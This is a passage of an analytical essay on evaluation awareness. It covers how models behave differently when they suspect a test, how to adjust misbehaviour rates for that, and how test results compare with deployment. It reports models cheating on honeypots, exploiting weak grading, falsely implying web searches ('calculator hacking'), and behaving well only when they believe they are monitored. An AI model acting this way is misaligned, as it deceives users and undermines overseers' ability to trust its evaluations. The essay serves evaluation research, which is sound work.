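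A weak response to the line could also have several explanations. Fable 5.1 may behave the same way whether or not it believes it is in a test. It may not have believed the line, or it may have recognized most of the tests without it, in which case the 57% already reflects how it behaves when it is aware of being tested. Measuring awareness in all four conditions would help distinguish these explanations, as long as the evaluator uses the measurements to check how the line affected awareness and not to drop episodes.

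With such measurements, an evaluator can also estimate the effect of awareness by dividing the change in misbehavior by the change in awareness. If a cue raised model A's awareness from 60% to 90%, its misbehavior rate would fall from 9.2% to 3.8%. Dividing this 5.4-point drop by 0.3 gives 18 points, the true difference between the model's unaware and aware misbehavior rates in an example without selection. But if the judge caught only half of the aware episodes, awareness would seem to rise by only 15 points, and the estimate would double to 36 points. The calculation also assumes that the cue affects behavior only by making the model aware.

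### Cues that don't create the natural belief

That last assumption is doubtful, because a model can read a line about testing as an instruction. "This is a test" may remind it that cheating is forbidden, and it might respond the same way to a line about honesty that doesn't mention tests. An evaluator can check this by adding the honesty line as another randomly assigned condition. If that line reduces cheating just as much, the original result is weak evidence about awareness. Without this check, a technique that trains a model to follow instructions closely could appear to make it more sensitive to tests.

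Telling a model that it is being evaluated may also produce a weaker or stronger belief than one the model forms itself. The effect can vary widely between kinds of task. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, announcing an evaluation made the trained marker appear in nearly all responses to harmful requests but in few agent runs. The announcement might also suggest a test of skill when the model would otherwise have suspected a test of ethics. OpenAI has run an experiment that states the objective outright.

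The wording could matter as much as the content. In a draft report covering 32,170 episodes, Jonnalagadda (2026) tested evaluation cues in prompts as an alternative to Knecht and colleagues' reasoning edits. His summary, *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, reports that labels for whether a prompt resembled an evaluation or real use predicted changes in refusal more reliably than remarks in the reasoning did. But the tests did not confirm any single added clause as the cause. Unlike the added clauses, the labels were not randomly assigned. Prompts that look like evaluations also differ from real ones in topic and style, so those differences could explain the changes in refusal.

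Evaluators should therefore assign several wordings at random within each scenario, using the same wordings for both techniques. They also need a cue that suggests real use, because a developer mainly wants to know how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. This cue is harder to write, since telling the model that nobody is testing it would be odd in real work and could make it more suspicious. More natural details, such as a plausible file history or a working link, may lower suspicion without mentioning tests, but they change the scenario as well as the model's belief about whether it is being tested.

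## Comparisons of evaluation results with deployment

Evaluators condition on awareness to predict what a model will do in deployment. A developer with deployment records can check test results against them, and OpenAI has published two such checks. One compares results from a safety test with similar decisions in deployment. The other uses a new model to replay past conversations and compares the results with the model's behavior after release. Both deal mainly with raw rates, so they give only indirect evidence about whether conditioned rates are closer to real behavior.

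### Respecting warnings in a test and in production

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models, working as AI agents, handled warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks in a safety test and in production. According to Infobae, a news site that reported the study's figures, the test measures whether an agent respects warnings, and the production cases came from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

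All six models did worse in the test than in production, according to Hsu and Arnesen's own summary. The percentages come from Infobae, which reports a gap of 10.2 to 37.4 points. It also reports that the models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0–83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6–23.5% of production cases. The test overstated misbehavior, whereas the usual worry is that evaluation awareness makes tests understate it.

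The objective a model inferred for the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Infobae reports that models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts in which they inferred the right objective and 22.8% of those in which they inferred the opposite one, compared with 46.1% overall. The opposite objective was resisting prompt injection, in which malicious instructions are hidden in material an agent reads, such as a file or web page. A warning in a file can look like an injected instruction, so a model that infers it is being tested on prompt injection has a reason to ignore the warning. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

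Selection could account for part of the difference between 61.3% and 22.8%. Some warnings in the test may look more like injections than others. Models would more often misread the objective and ignore the warning when shown these, and might ignore them in real work too.

### Telling the model what the test measures

Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment that doesn't have this problem. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance, but naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one moved success substantially in opposite directions.

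The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models already mentioned an evaluation in most test cases. Telling them plainly that they were being evaluated could matter only in the remaining 16–43%. If awareness alone lowered success by 20 percentage points, the statement would lower the overall rate by only 3 to 9 points, which an experiment could easily miss.

The second result may not come only from beliefs about the test, because naming the correct objective also reminds the model to respect warnings.

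The plain statement's lack of effect and the large drop in cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 described earlier also seem to conflict, but both results can be right. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the line added in that test called the environment part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour", so it hinted at the objective as well as announcing a test. The models and the kinds of misbehavior also differed.

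### What an unaware-only rate would have repaired

Dropping every test case in which the model mentioned an evaluation would have removed the cases in which it stated the right objective as well as those in which it stated a wrong one. The effect on the success rate depends on the mix of right and wrong guesses. The next table shows the success rate in the other 30% of test cases, calculated from Infobae's figures on the assumption that models were aware in 70% of cases and always guessed one of the two objectives.

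| Guessed the right objective | Guessed the opposite objective | Implied success in unaware cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of cases | 50% of cases | 74.8% |
| 35% | 35% | 55.6% |
| 50% | 20% | 36.3% |

The raw success rate is 46.1% in every row. Filtering moves the result closer to production in the first two rows, until it overshoots, and further away in the third. The direction changes when about 61% of the aware cases involve the right guess. An evaluator who knew only how often each model was aware couldn't tell whether the filter would help.

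Wrong guesses probably don't explain the whole gap either. The six gaps run from 10.2 to 37.4 points, so their average must lie between 14.7 and 32.9 points. If the overall figure of 46.1% weights each model equally, average success in production was between about 61% and 79%. Models that guessed the right objective succeeded 61.3% of the time, near the bottom of that range. So even these models seem to have done no better than in production, and possibly much worse.

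The test cases may have been harder than the production cases. Infobae reports that the study describes its pairing of the two as approximate, and real warnings may be clearer or easier to obey than staged ones. Conditioning on awareness can't correct for such a difference, because it would remain even if no model suspected anything. It also can't remove wrong guesses that a model acts on without stating them. As with Gemini's different suspicions, an evaluator would learn more from separate rates for each objective the model inferred than from a single rate for unaware cases.

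### Whether rankings survive

A developer choosing between two techniques can tolerate inaccurate misbehavior rates if the test still ranks the techniques correctly. OpenAI says that models with better scores on the warnings test still tended to do better in production, which suggests that the test remained useful for comparing models.

The largest and smallest gaps differ by 27.2 points, so two models that respect warnings equally often in production could score 27 points apart in the test. A developer can therefore infer little about which model is safer from small differences in score.

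Six models are also too few to measure the agreement between test and production rates well. If the six pairs of rates had a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 0.98. The finding that all six did worse in the test is firmer, since six coin tosses would all land the same way only once in 32 times. But all six took the same test, so a single flaw in it could have lowered every score, and their shared result is weak evidence about other tests.

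After incidents during internal use of a long-running agent, OpenAI built tests from the observed failures. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behavior in production. However, it also rebuilt the safeguards around the model at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

Rankings may carry over to deployment less reliably when a test consists of obvious traps. On a set of honeypots, tasks that deliberately offer a way to cheat, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws by accident. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5, and that its advantage is mostly limited to recognizable traps. The work took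 a few days and used one ordinary task as a control, and peralice calls it very tentative.

### Replaying real conversations

Instead of correcting for awareness, evaluators can give models fewer reasons to suspect a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next response. A grader model then checks the responses for each kind of misbehavior, and the share it flags is the forecast rate for deployment. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real conversations. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks used the same basic approach.

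The team measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate detector judged whether each transcript came from an evaluation, one monitor checked for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test, and another checked for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. A model that reasons about how a hidden grader will score it is metagaming, whether or not it believes it is in a test. A model can also correctly believe it is in a test but misjudge what the test rewards.

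| Measure | Production | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector calls the transcript an evaluation | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Model says it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

All three rates in the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates, so at most about 0.05% of the replayed conversations would contain a statement about an alignment test. Excluding so few conversations could hardly change the rate of a common misbehavior, so conditioning on verbalized awareness is almost unnecessary here.

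The forecast was far too low for one rare misbehavior, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. With GPT-5.4, it occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 production cases, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Metagaming at 2.6 times its production rate would affect about 310 cases per 100,000. If metagaming occurred mostly where a model would otherwise misbehave, even this low rate could hide every case of calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the forecast error to differences between the replay software and the live service, which they say they have since addressed.

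The forecasts were otherwise informative, with a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of misbehavior and model. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI's existing tests of difficult prompts also covered, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests.

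But for GPT-5.4, the method did only about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many of the rates hardly changed. For the behaviors that did change, replaying conversations had the smaller error in 8 of 11 cases. These changes matter most to a developer comparing techniques.

Evaluators outside OpenAI can try a weaker version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, somewhat better than guessing.

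### Cues from simulated tools

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat because an agent may read files, run programs and contact other services, and an evaluator can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the same date, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services.

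In a test of realism, another model had to pick the real continuation of a conversation when shown it alongside a simulated one. The model wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean the model couldn't tell them apart.

That result depends on the judge, a model based on GPT-5.4. OpenAI warns that a later generation of models may easily recognize an environment that seemed realistic to an earlier one, and that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation even when the task is real. This may be why GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness much more often on the replayed coding tasks than earlier models had in the original records, though Astra may also be more suspicious in general.

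Anthropic uses a similar comparison for automated coding audits. Judges mistook the audit for the real transcript in 4.6% of pairs at first, and in 32.8% once the auditor had real system prompts, tools and codebases. Anthropic found this measure smoother and more reliable than the rate of verbalized awareness. However, it measures how realistic the test looks to a judge, and a tested model may act on clues the judge overlooks.

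### False suspicion in real use

Models sometimes suspect a test during real work, so even a test that no model suspected would differ from deployment. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which nine models classified 1,000 transcripts. All nine labeled transcripts as tests too often. Being asked directly may have made them suspicious, but models also raise the possibility of a test unprompted.

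| Real use examined | What counted as suspicion | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex decisions about warnings, six models (Hsu and Arnesen, as reported by Infobae) | Reasoning mentions an evaluation | 4.6–23.5% |
| OpenAI employees' coding tasks (described earlier) | Signs of evaluation awareness | 0.76% |
| ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.2 (Williams and colleagues) | Metagaming | 0.12% |
| ChatGPT responses (OpenAI) | Metagaming, confirmed by people | about 0.03% |
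| Internal Codex conversations (OpenAI) | Metagaming, confirmed by people | about 0.01% |

The rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000, partly because the models and measures differ. For example, OpenAI's summary of the warnings study refers to metagaming, while Infobae refers to recognizing an evaluation, so the first row may include thoughts about graders or monitors. The choice of moments to measure probably matters too. Most conversations give a model no reason to think about tests, while a sudden warning or restriction resembles an obstacle that a test designer would invent. Suspicion may therefore be most common when a model has a chance to misbehave, in which case an average over all traffic would understate how common it is at those moments.

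At the higher rates, an evaluator should account for suspicion when estimating how often a model will misbehave in production. In the original example, both models misbehave in 2% of aware episodes, while A misbehaves in 20% of unaware episodes and B in 15%. Suppose A suspects a test in 23.5% of real decisions and B in 4.6%, and each behaves the same whether its suspicion is right or wrong. A then misbehaves in 15.8% of production decisions and B in 14.4%. B is still safer, but by 1.4 percentage points instead of the 5-point difference between their unaware-only rates.

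A developer may not want to count on that benefit. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test could stop doing so once it gets better at recognizing real work. OpenAI raises a similar concern that a model that behaves well because it believes it is being monitored might misbehave whenever it concludes that it isn't. The production rate measures how the model behaves now, but the unaware-only rate may be a better guide to how it would behave if it no longer mistook real work for a test.

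### Designing a validation study

To find out whether conditioning helps, a developer would have to compare conditioned estimates with misbehavior rates in production, as Williams and colleagues did with their forecasts. It could train several versions of one model that differ only in the safety technique, run the same test on each, and calculate their raw, unaware-only and matched misbehavior rates. It would then randomly split real traffic among the versions and measure misbehavior with the same grader used in the test.

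The developer should finalize the awareness threshold, the matching rules and the resulting estimates before looking at production data. It should also build the test cases from real decisions of the kind it will count in production, so that the test cases and production decisions match more closely than they did in the warnings study.

Scoring the estimates requires measuring both the error in each model's rate and the error in the difference between models, because the best estimates of the rates may not give the best estimate of the difference, as the example with false suspicion illustrates.

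| Estimate | Model A | Model B | A minus B | Average error in the rates | Error in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 15.8% | 14.4% | 1.4 points | – | – |
| Raw | 9.2% | 12.4% | −3.2 points | 4.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Unaware-only | 20.0% | 15.0% | 5.0 points | 2.4 points | 3.6 points |
| Matched on awareness | 14.0% | 10.7% | 3.3 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |

The unaware-only rates are closest to the production rates, but matching gives a better estimate of the difference between the models. Both methods identify the safer model, while the raw rates don't. The ranking of the methods could change with other awareness rates or a worse judge, so the study would need techniques that affect awareness in different ways, including one that discourages models from mentioning tests.

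Two or three techniques wouldn't be enough to establish whether the unaware-only estimate is usually closer to production than the raw one. If the developer counts how often it is closer, six techniques give a statistically significant result only if the same estimate is closer for all six. With twelve, the same estimate would have to be closer for at least ten.

Each version would also need a lot of traffic. To estimate a misbehavior rate of 35 per 100,000 to within about 20% of its value, a developer needs roughly 96 cases of misbehavior, which takes about 270,000 conversations per technique. For a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, the developer needs more than 5 million conversations per technique.

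Production figures also contain errors. OpenAI notes that monitors may miss misbehavior, and that when safeguards block an action, developers can learn less about what the model would have done without them. The study should therefore count blocked attempts as misbehavior and have people check a random sample of the conversations the monitor did not flag.

The most important techniques to include are those that produce models that look safe in tests but fail in use, but a developer can't responsibly give such a model to real users. Instead, the developer could use a harmless substitute like the planted markers described earlier, such as a formatting habit that the model drops whenever it recognizes a test. The developer could then check an unaware-only or matched estimate against how often the habit appears in real work.
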